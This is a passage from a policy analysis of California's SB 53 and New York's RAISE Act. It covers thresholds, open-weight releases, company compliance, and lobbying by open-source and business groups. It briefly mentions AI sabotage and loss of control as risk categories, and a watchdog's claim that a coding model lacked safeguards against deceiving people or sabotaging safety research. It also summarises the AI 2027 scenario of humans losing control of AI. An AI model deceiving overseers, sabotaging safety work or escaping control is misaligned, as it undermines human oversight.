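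The institute probably also put xAI in the wrong tier. The revenue test includes affiliates, meaning companies under common control. Musk controls both xAI and SpaceX, whose revenue is far above $500 million. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI are covered on their own account, xAI very probably is, and Google probably is. Meta's coverage is less certain.

OpenAI and xAI both release open-weight models. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* describes xAI's release in August 2025, the same month OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* notes that xAI's licence forbids using the model to train other large models, so "open" here means little more than that people can download it.

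Both releases came before SB 53 took effect, so neither required a report. OpenAI's model almost certainly would not have needed one anyway, because even if all of its roughly 120 billion parameters were active for every token, it would have had to train on about 140 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Grok 3 could be the first real test. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported in February that Musk had confirmed plans to publish the model's weights. xAI trained Grok 3 on about 200,000 processors. If they were Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks, so Grok 3 may well count as a frontier model.

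Publishing Grok 3's weights would be a deployment, but SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model. xAI first offered Grok 3 to users in February 2025, so it could argue that it owed no report. That would be odd, because opening a model changes the risk more than many updates do. The Attorney General could reply that a model is new to the public when people can first download it, but the law's text does not settle the point. Since xAI's practice is to open older models after replacing them, the question could arise repeatedly.

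### How companies have complied

The largest companies were already familiar with most of the paperwork SB 53 requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had already published safety policies, including Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg Law that companies covered by SB 53 were "basically already doing these things".

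Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning safety practices as competition grew.

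OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. The framework sets out three tiers of danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. At the second tier for weapons, a model can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The framework is much vaguer about reporting incidents, where OpenAI commits to analysing whether the law requires a report and, if so, filing one by the deadline.

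Anthropic and OpenAI also keep safety policies separate from the frameworks they adopt under SB 53. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. This could weaken SB 53, because the penalty for breaking a framework applies to the one adopted under the law. A company could put modest promises in that framework and ambitious ones in its voluntary policy, though it would still have to avoid misleading the public about either.

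The first public accusation of an SB 53 violation concerned OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, and came before the company had published the newer document. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring models at that level to have protections against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

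OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that its wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. It said, however, that proxy tests and expert judgment had found none. Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. SB 53's good-faith exception protects statements but does not excuse a developer from following its framework, so it would not settle the dispute. OpenAI would have to persuade a court to accept its reading of the framework. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

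In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 penalises these kinds of conduct when they involve a company's framework. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although an unfair-competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas about its safety incidents with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

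## Did the critics of SB 1047 accept SB 53?

Most critics of SB 1047 neither accepted nor opposed SB 53. Oakland Privacy, which had wanted changes to SB 1047, supported the new bill. EFF, Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the AI Alliance appear to have taken no public position on it. The organisations that registered against SB 53 were all business groups that had also registered against SB 1047.

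### The registered positions

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the registered positions on SB 1047 in June 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee did the same for SB 53 in April 2025, when the bill contained only whistleblower protection and the plan for CalCompute. The Assembly committee analyzed SB 53 in July 2025, after disclosure duties were added, and again in September 2025, after amendments narrowed them.

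| Registered position | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, April 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support: AI safety and AI policy groups | 14 | 11 | 17 | 19 |
| Support: companies and investors | 20 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Support: children's, youth and parents' groups | 0 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Support: digital-rights and privacy groups | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Support: unions | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
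| Support: others | 4 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Support: total | 39 | 16 | 38 | 54 |
| Support if amended | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oppose unless amended | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Oppose | 19 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The sorting is approximate because some names are obscure and some groups would fit in two rows. Encode counts as one group in the July and September columns, although the committee listed it under three names.

The fairest comparison is between the list of SB 1047's opponents from June 2024 and the list of SB 53's from July 2025, because the same committee compiled both at about the same point in the session. The number of opponents, including conditional ones, fell from 21 to six. Some of the drop means little, because SB 1047's opponents included groups with no obvious stake in frontier AI, such as the California Land Title Association, the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade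 Association. By September 2025, nine of the original 21 had registered against SB 53 (assuming that the "Business Software Association" on the later list is BSA, the Software Alliance). Most of the other twelve came from outside the technology industry.

All 21 registered opponents of SB 1047 were companies or business associations. Only business groups registered against SB 53 too, but this was no change, because the open-source groups had not registered against SB 1047 either.

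Support changed more than opposition did. In June 2024, about half of SB 1047's supporters were startups, investors and other small firms. By September 2025, children's, youth and parents' groups outnumbered companies among SB 53's supporters. Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) shows why the bill appealed to these groups. It compares AI with social media and argues that early transparency rules for social media could have protected children. People who build or share open models therefore contributed little to the wider coalition for SB 53.

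Nobody registered against the April version of SB 53, but six business groups registered against the July version, which added disclosure duties. These groups also objected to the whistleblower clauses, so their silence in April doesn't show that they accepted whistleblower protection. Some of them may have ignored the bill when it was small.

The lists also can't show what anyone thought of mandatory audits. The organisations on the July list were responding to the 8 July text, which had no audit requirement. The committee proposed audits in its analysis for the 16 July hearing, and Wiener had removed them by the 5 September version.

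Lists of supporters and opponents can be out of date. The committee warned in September that some groups might not have reconsidered their positions, because the latest amendments had gone into print only the week before. The Chamber of Progress, one of two outright opponents in July, was still objecting to a $100 million threshold for computing costs that had been in the April version but was no longer in the bill.

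### Oakland Privacy and EFF

Oakland Privacy moved from "support if amended" on SB 1047 to plain support for SB 53. It registered its support by April 2025, when the bill covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, and was still listed as a supporter in July and September, after Wiener added the disclosure duties. Among the digital-rights and open-source groups that criticized SB 1047, it is the only one that clearly endorsed SB 53.

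The lists don't include reasons, but SB 53 has no counterpart to SB 1047's rules on identifying the customers of computing clusters. Oakland Privacy campaigns against surveillance, so this was probably a large part of why it treated the two bills differently. If so, its support for SB 53 shows that a privacy group can accept disclosure duties on big developers. It is weaker evidence that people whose main concern is open models would accept them.

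EFF's absence is harder to interpret. In 2024 EFF asked Wiener to cut SB 1047 down to CalCompute. A year later he introduced almost exactly that, plus whistleblower protection, but EFF does not appear on the April list or either of the later ones.

EFF (2025) reviewed that year's California legislative session and named the bills EFF had backed and fought, but it did not mention SB 53. EFF had supported S.B. 524, which requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report, and S.B. 7, which would have given workers more information about how their employers use AI. It had also supported two of Wiener's other bills, one on masked police officers and one on data about people who seek gender-affirming or reproductive care.

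So EFF had no general quarrel with Wiener and was willing to support disclosure about AI. SB 53 probably did not matter much to it, which fits its complaint in 2024 that a focus on catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Indifference falls well short of approval, and EFF could easily become an opponent again if a future amendment affected privacy or speech.

### The critics who wrote letters

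Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face are also missing from the June 2024 list, although they were among the most prominent critics of SB 1047. They sent their *SB 1047 Letter* (2024) directly to Wiener on 8 August, seven weeks after the committee published the list. Mozilla also made its case in Semafor, The Hill and the San Francisco Examiner.

Their absence from the SB 53 lists therefore proves nothing by itself. None of the three seems to have published a letter or statement on SB 53, which counts for more. The AI Alliance seems to have been silent too, and its silence is more informative because it was evidently following state AI bills in the summer of 2025. That June, while SB 53 was before California's legislature, the Alliance wrote to New York's legislative leaders against the RAISE Act.

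In June 2026, Mozilla, Hugging Face, GitHub and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs asked for targeted amendments to a different Californian law, the AI Transparency Act. The Act, as then drafted, had provisions on revoking licences, but open-source licences are meant to be permanent and irrevocable. The coalition said it supported the Act's regulatory aim.

That episode makes these organisations' silence on SB 53 somewhat more meaningful. They read transparency laws and object when a clause conflicts with how open licences work. SB 53 has no such clause. It seems more likely that they saw nothing in it worth campaigning against than that they disliked it and kept quiet. But they may also have been short of staff, or reluctant to spend effort on a bill that affected few of their members.

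### The open-source argument in other hands

The complaint about strangers' modifications did come up against SB 53, but it came from trade associations. In July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told Wiener that the bill would require developers to report downstream incidents, which they called "infeasible for a developer who does not control the AI system". They specifically mentioned open-source models. In September, the Chamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet asked him to state that a developer's duties did not extend to models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified.

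This request was reasonable, and Wiener did not fully grant it, since the enacted text leaves the status of modified copies somewhat unclear. But "infeasible" was too strong, because even the July version required developers to report only incidents they had discovered.

The same coalition also argued that the bill should cover models according to their risk, whatever the size of the company. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, as an example of a small developer with powerful models. A law built on this principle could have hurt open-weight developers by covering many more of them than SB 53 does, including some with little money for compliance. The coalition's letters are therefore weak evidence of what the open-source community wanted.

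Much of the rest of the coalition's case was unrelated to openness. The coalition compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its security cameras online. It asked for broader rights to redact, more time to investigate incidents and at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. Wiener addressed several of these concerns in later amendments.

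The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association had opposed SB 1047 outright but took the softer position of "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. BSA moved from conditional opposition to SB 1047 to outright opposition to SB 53. Despite its softer position, CCIA joined the Chamber of Progress in asking Newsom to veto SB 53 after it passed, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

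Lawmakers seem to have learned from the fight over SB 1047. In July the Assembly committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency. The proposal covered only models that the developer still controlled, which exempted open-weight releases. A year earlier the committee had described the shutdown clause in SB 1047 as a "source of constant consternation for the open-source community".

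### Andreessen Horowitz and Meta

Andreessen Horowitz still objected to SB 53, but with a different emphasis. In a16z's *SB 1047*, an interview about the earlier bill, the firm warned that developers would be liable for the downstream use or modification of their models and could go to jail for perjury. SB 53 has no perjury clause, and according to *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, it creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

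Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, gave SB 53 a mixed review. According to Tech Policy Press, he told reporters that it included "some thoughtful provisions" for startups. But Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) quotes his warning that it "risks squeezing out startups". The law's text gives that warning little support, since a developer with revenue of up to $500 million has light duties at most and faces no fine under SB 53.

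The firm's deeper objection was to states making such rules at all. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that the firm's head of AI policy and chief legal officer saw a constitutional problem in many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, because the US Constitution limits how states can regulate interstate commerce. In *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), Vanessa Day, director of the American Innovators Network, the lobbying group the firm backs, shares the aim of greater transparency but warns of 50 different state regimes. She also objects to "regulating AI at the model level".

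Someone who holds that last view would object to a disclosure duty in any state law, however lenient the law was toward open models. Removing the release ban may have made Andreessen Horowitz less alarmed, but it could not win the firm's support.

Meta responded more warmly. It had opposed SB 1047, and it is the largest American company to have built its AI strategy around open weights. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes a Meta spokesperson calling SB 53 "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, which is the closest any major open-weight developer has come to endorsing the bill.

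But Meta risked little by endorsing SB 53 after it had become law. Tech Policy Press notes that neither Meta nor OpenAI had openly championed the bill beforehand. Trade groups whose members include some of the large AI companies had asked for a veto, and Industry Insider reported a "massive outpouring of late-session lobbying dollars". A company that says little in public while its trade association fights a bill can later welcome the law or regret it, depending on how things turn out.

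OpenAI took a similar route. Before the signing, it sent Newsom a letter that did not mention SB 53 but argued that companies meeting federal or European standards should count as complying with California's rules. Afterwards it said it was pleased that the law offered a path to harmony with the federal government. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register support for the bill. It doesn't publish the weights of its leading models, so its support isn't evidence of what open developers thought. In its letter, Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", which shows how far the bill had moved from SB 1047.

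### Agreement between named people

Individual critics went further than the organisations. The most prominent, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that SB 1047 would penalise developers unnecessarily, stifle the open-source community and hold back academic research. After the veto, Newsom asked her to lead his working group on frontier AI, together with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

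The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. Its motto was "trust but verify", and the parts the Assembly committee quotes make a strong case for disclosure. The report cites the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about lung cancer, and argues that AI companies likewise know more about their products' risks than anyone else. It recommends that developers report harmful incidents and that downstream users be able to report them voluntarily. It also suggests protecting employees who report risks in good faith, even if nobody has broken a law.

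Open-source critics could also find their own ideas in the report. It recommends that lawmakers focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. This was the central idea of *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, the 2024 paper that defended open release. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both. SB 53 partly adopts the idea by excluding risks from information people can already find elsewhere.

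The report did not endorse SB 53 or any other bill, as Wiener's office acknowledged. It called third-party risk assessment "essential", on the grounds that developers alone cannot fully understand their models' dangers, but SB 53 does not require it. The report also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, which SB 53 uses.

When the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced the signing of SB 53, it called the law "responsive to the recommendations in the report". Li eventually commented in a joint statement with Cuéllar and Chayes, released with the announcement. They said the law moved California towards the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" that they had set out. Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047 partly on behalf of open source, therefore approved of SB 53's direction, though the statement did not endorse every clause.

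An earlier agreement came from Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had supported it. In October 2024, about two weeks after the veto, they published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in TIME. They proposed that leading developers should:

- tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a model, even before release;
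- publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow;
- publish their safety cases, meaning their arguments that a model is safe enough, and their assessments of its risks;
- protect whistleblowers.

None of these proposals requires anyone to withhold a model. SB 53 includes whistleblower protection and a weaker form of the third proposal, since large developers have to publish only summaries of their risk assessments. It does not require them to publish the principles they train a model to follow. In July 2025, the Assembly committee suggested a requirement similar to the first proposal, under which developers would notify the Attorney General the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own capability thresholds, but the enacted law does not include it.

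Both men later viewed SB 53 favourably. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, was listed as a supporter by July 2025. In August Ball wrote that the bill's drafters had shown respect for technical reality and some legislative restraint. Of all the evidence on SB 53, this comes closest to showing that the two camps can agree, because a safety advocate and an SB 1047 critic first agreed on principles and then each thought well of a bill that partly follows them.

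Kokotajlo also contributed to a second joint text. He and his colleagues had written *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years and humans may lose control of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, from whom EFF borrowed its phishing example in 2024, had written *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and argue that trying to keep powerful models out of circulation would make society more fragile. The two camps disagree about nearly everything that made SB 1047 seem urgent to some people and unnecessary to others.

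*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, records agreement that transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial, and that governments need the capacity to track what the AI industry is doing. The support for auditing goes beyond SB 53. But this is agreement on general policy, which is easier to reach than agreement on who must audit whom and what happens when a model fails.

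These texts show that the two positions are compatible, since informed people on each side have signed the same proposals. They don't show how common such agreement is. None of the signers speaks for Mozilla, EFF or Hugging Face, and Kokotajlo represents the safety side in both joint texts.

### Why the reception was quieter

The simplest explanation is that Wiener had dropped the provisions the critics disliked. SB 53 does not ban the release of any model or make developers vouch for how others will use it. Even the business coalition, in its letter opposing the bill, said it "greatly appreciate[d] the effort to focus on transparency" compared with SB 1047. The community groups never explained their silence, but their main complaint in 2024 was about having to prove that modified copies were safe, and SB 53 has no such requirement.

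Their silence is also evidence against the idea that they accepted SB 53 only because lobbyists had removed most of its substance. CalMatters (2025) described California's technology laws that year as "watered down", with Wiener's bill as an example. That is fair when SB 53 is compared with SB 1047, but most of the changes that weakened SB 53 itself came in late summer. In July the bill still had several of the stricter provisions that Wiener later removed, and the committee was about to add audits. Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the AI Alliance do not seem to have objected to that version either.

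The July version of SB 53 let an official change who was covered, a power that Mozilla and its co-signers had attacked in SB 1047. From 2027 the Attorney General could have redefined "large developer", though only to include well-resourced companies at the frontier. The critics apparently did not write again, which suggests that responsibility for modified copies had worried them more than this power did in 2024, or that the new limits reassured them.

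SB 53 affects few developers, but that cannot by itself explain the change, because SB 1047 affected even fewer when critics began to attack it. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted only three models above SB 53's thresholds. In June 2024, the Assembly committee estimated that a model would fall under SB 1047 only if it used about ten times as much computing power as any then in existence. EFF and Mozilla were objecting to what that bill might do to future models.

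Coverage may still have mattered to open-source groups looking several years ahead. SB 1047 would have applied its full duties to any developer that crossed its thresholds, including a non-profit laboratory. SB 53 places only light duties on a developer with modest revenue, however large its models become. These groups therefore had less to fear from SB 53, even though SB 1047 would not have covered any existing model.

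The fight over preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws, better explains how investors responded to SB 53 than how open-source community groups did. Congress debated a moratorium on state AI laws during the first half of 2025, and groups on both sides put much of their effort into that debate. But the Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill on 1 July, a week before the version of SB 53 with disclosure duties appeared. The open-source groups then had more than two months to attack SB 53 before the legislature passed it.

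President Trump issued an executive order on a national AI policy on 11 December, more than two months after Newsom signed SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* describes the order as a threat to the law. The order may explain why critics did not return to SB 53 in 2026, but not why they were silent in the summer of 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and the American Innovators Network already had a federal standard as their main demand when Newsom signed, so they had less reason to argue over the details of a state law that they hoped Congress would override.

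The bill's origins probably discouraged opposition too. Wiener had built SB 53 on the report of Newsom's own working group, so a second veto was less likely. Large trade associations had the resources to ask for one anyway, but a non-profit with a small policy staff had good reason to work on other things, whatever it thought of the bill.

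## Why did the RAISE Act meet open-source opposition when it was mainly a disclosure law?

The AI Alliance seems to have taken no position on SB 53, but it opposed New York's RAISE Act both before the legislature passed it and before Governor Hochul signed it. The two bills had a lot in common. Transformer called the RAISE Act "primarily a transparency bill", and most of its clauses covered what developers had to publish, record and report. Unlike SB 53, it also banned developers from releasing some models. That ban explains some of the Alliance's opposition, but the Alliance also objected to the reporting duties.

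### The bill that passed in June 2025

As passed by the legislature, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. A model counted as frontier if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. The definition also covered models trained to imitate a frontier model ("distilled" from it) at a cost above $5 million.

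Before deploying a frontier model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version and show the Attorney General an almost complete copy on request. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections against "critical harm" and its tests for that risk, including whether someone could increase the risk by misusing or modifying the model. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing, without meaningful human intervention, something that would be a crime if a person did it.

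Developers had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that made it reasonable to believe one had happened. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill gave nobody else a right to sue.

Two clauses went beyond disclosure. One required developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the other barred them from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Transformer and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) both describe the ban as applying when the developer itself found such a risk. The bill's text has no such limit, so the Attorney General could have challenged a release that the developer honestly thought was safe.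 The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under "strict liability", which is also misleading because the ban covered only unreasonable risks.

Publishing a model's weights counted as deploying it, so the ban covered open releases, but it was gentler on them than it sounds. Harm done by another person counted against the developer only if three conditions held:

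- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities;
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

An open-weight developer would have struggled with the last condition, because it could have kept the weights private. But a terrorist attack is rarely a probable consequence of publishing a model, even if it is possible. Read literally, the bill would therefore rarely have blocked an open release over what other people might do with the model.

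The incident-reporting requirement could have caused open developers more trouble. Reportable incidents included "malicious use" of a model's weights and the critical failure of controls on modifying a model, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. People routinely modify open models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. If a model was capable enough to be dangerous, its developer might have had to report each such copy to the state within three days of learning about it.

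### Four letters against the bill

The bill's critics were writing about different versions of it. On 12 May 2025, the R Street Institute (2025), a think tank, joined a coalition letter with the Chamber of Progress, CCIA, NetChoice, BSA and several others. They objected to fines based on a company's computing costs, a provision in the bill introduced in March but not in the version that passed. CCIA and NetChoice, both trade associations, also wrote their own letters.

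| | Coalition, 12 May | CCIA, 3 June | AI Alliance, 10 June | NetChoice, 17 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the bill | As introduced | Before the last changes | As passed | As passed |
| Open source | Not mentioned | Main subject | Main subject | Not mentioned |
| Responsibility for others' misuse | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| Computing threshold | No comment | No comment | Attacks | No comment |
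| Disclosure and reporting | Attacks as costly paperwork | No comment of its own | Attacks as useless | Attacks as compelled speech |

None of the four letters discusses the RAISE Act's ban on dangerous releases, and the main open-source letters on SB 1047 did not discuss that bill's ban either.

The AI Alliance first objected that developers would have to assess and reduce risks across "an indefinite range of downstream uses". It argued that this would require them to predict the future and take responsibility for risks that other people took. It also objected that the limits on a developer's responsibility rested on "untested concepts", such as whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented a harmful use. These concepts are standard in negligence law, although courts have yet to apply them to an open model.

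The legislature had also just made this part of the bill much easier on developers. Under the previous version, published by the New York State Senate, a developer was responsible for harm caused by a stranger if the developer had made that harm "substantially easier or more likely". The developer of a capable open model could easily have been held responsible under that test. The Alliance's wording shows that it was reading the newer version, but it did not credit the legislature for the change.

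The Alliance also said that the bill made open developers liable for harms they could not prevent, and so "would likely serve as a de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. The bill did not let victims sue, so the liability it created was a state penalty for breaking its rules. It prohibited releasing a model only if the model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and the Alliance did not estimate how many open models would meet that test. In a summary on its website, the Alliance dropped "likely" and warned that the bill was "effectively blocking" open frontier releases.

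The prediction is more plausible if it means that companies would have been cautious. A company unsure what "unreasonable" meant might have withheld a model that a court would have allowed, or, as the Alliance suggested, offered it under a licence that excluded New York companies. Startups that rely on free models would then have lost access to them. The Alliance was mostly wrong to warn of obligations on people who build AI derived from frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling a frontier model would have had no duties, because it would not have met the threshold of $100 million spent on training frontier models.

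The Alliance's complaint about the computing threshold had more substance. It argued that the number of operations is a bad proxy for risk because small, efficient models already compete with the largest ones. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047. Both arguments have the same drawback for open source, since a computing threshold protects small open developers.

Finally, the Alliance objected to disclosure itself. It said the safety protocol would distract developers from their existing risk work and would "do little or nothing to improve model security". This suggests that open-source critics object to more than responsibility for downstream use, because a developer can describe its own tests without controlling anybody else. Part of the Alliance's complaint was that the bill set no clear standard for a satisfactory protocol. That was fair, since the protections had to be "reasonable"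 and the penalties were large. But the Alliance did not propose a clearer standard or say what disclosure it would accept.

The Alliance, however, was apparently silent on SB 53, which from July 2025 also required published safety plans and used the same computing threshold as the RAISE Act. This suggests that those features alone did not provoke its opposition to the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act's release ban may have made the difference. The reason may also have been more local, since IBM, one of the Alliance's founders, has its headquarters in New York State.

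CCIA (2025) made a more precise case for open source. It compared the developer to an engine maker, who is not to blame if a mechanic modifies the engine and it explodes. It also objected to a clause that voided any contract term shifting liability for a violation onto users. Open-source licences have disclaimed liability since at least the first GNU General Public License, a widely used software licence, and CCIA argued that open developers could not function without such disclaimers. An open developer may never deal with its users, and so may have no chance to negotiate terms with them as a company with a closed model can with each large customer.

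CCIA somewhat exaggerated the clause's effect, since it would have voided disclaimers only for violations of the RAISE Act and left the rest of a licence intact. But the clause did conflict with the way open licences work, and the legislature deleted it before passing the bill. This was the only objection specific to open source that lawmakers could fix without weakening the safety rules much.

The other two letters make no arguments that depend on open models. Hedger (2025), writing for NetChoice, asked Hochul to veto the bill, arguing that it blamed developers for criminals' actions, used vague standards and added to a patchwork of state laws. He also argued that making companies describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm compels speech and so raises First Amendment concerns. That objection also applies to SB 53's safety frameworks, and exempting open models would not address it.

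The May coalition objected mainly to annual audits, testing before deployment and responsibility for third parties. It warned that the bill could require "affirmative approval" for new models, though no version did. It also complained that fines depended on "personnel headcount". The only matching clause in the New York Senate's March text set a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee, payable to the employee, for retaliating against whistleblowers. The legislature removed both the audits and the whistleblower section before passing the bill. According to MultiState, the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said existing New York labour law already covered most of the same conduct.

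### Who was speaking?

The AI Alliance wrote on behalf of "model providers, developers, academic experts, and nonprofits". *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), a report for The Verge, lists Uber and Databricks among the alliance's members, alongside founders such as Meta and IBM. New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon and several other universities are also members.

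On 23 November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding on the bill, the Alliance began running advertisements headed "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". By Field's estimate, it spent between $17,000 and $25,000, and the advertisements may have reached more than two million people. They asked for AI development that was "open, trustworthy", but their main message was that the bill would slow an industry with 400,000 high-tech jobs. If the Alliance's main worry was strangers' misuse of open models, it might have been expected to mention this, though downstream liability is hard to explain in a short advertisement.

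The evidence shows only that the universities belonged to the Alliance, which campaigned against the bill. Nobody has shown that they approved its letter, so Field's headline goes further than this evidence when it calls them "part of the push" against the bill. Field asked the universities whether they knew about the advertisements. Only Northeastern replied, and it had offered no comment by the time the article appeared. The universities had little direct reason to oppose the bill, because it exempted their academic research, but their names made the Alliance look more like a community than a trade body.

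The Alliance also spent much less than the American Innovators Network, the lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz backs. Transformer found that the network had spent nearly $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act alone, which Google displayed more than six million times. Other ads from the network warned that overregulation could eliminate thousands of technology jobs. Bores told Transformer that he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies and that some had replied in detail. He complained that Californian venture capital groups had declined to suggest changes and then paid to kill the bill.

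Few independent open-source or digital-rights groups seem to have taken a side on the RAISE Act. Mozilla, EleutherAI and EFF seem to have no public position on it, and Hugging Face appears only as a member of the Alliance. EFF does follow legislation in Albany, where it joined 17 other groups in opposing a later bill that would make web crawlers disclose their identity and purpose. As far as the record shows, the opposition that called itself open source consisted of one company-founded coalition and one trade association.

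The bill had more supporters than opponents. The San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators, of which 73 supported the bill, including letters from AI safety groups, startups, venture capital firms and independent experts. In December, more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed, in a letter organised by the advocacy groups ParentsTogether and the Tech Oversight Project (2025). Some of the parents had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media, although the bill addressed catastrophes on a far larger scale.

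### Hochul's rewrite

A New York governor can sign a bill on the condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, called "chapter amendments", in a separate bill. Hochul first proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with that of California's law, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Bores and the Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, accepted the Californian text as a base and negotiated some of their own provisions back in.

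Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during these talks. Hochul was raising money for her re-election at the time, with help from both sides. The newspaper, citing The New York Times, reports that Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000, and that an investor who backed the campaign against the bill helped arrange another in San Francisco. Neither event proves that donations changed the law.

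Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025. The final wording comes from the amendment, as published by the New York State Senate (2026).

| Subject | Text passed in June 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Release at unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban |
| Safeguards | Must be "appropriate" to prevent unreasonable risk | The developer must follow its own framework |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations |
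| Developers with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on training computing | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | No separate rule |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, sometimes before any harm | Within 72 hours, almost always after harm |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
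| Registration and fee | None | Required of large frontier developers |

Field reported that Hochul had lengthened the deadline for reporting incidents, but the deadline remained 72 hours. The definition of an incident did change and now follows SB 53. It covers only incidents that have already caused harm, apart from deception by a model, and no longer includes the general category of "malicious use". As a result, an open-weight developer no longer risks having to report every dangerous copy of its model that it hears about.

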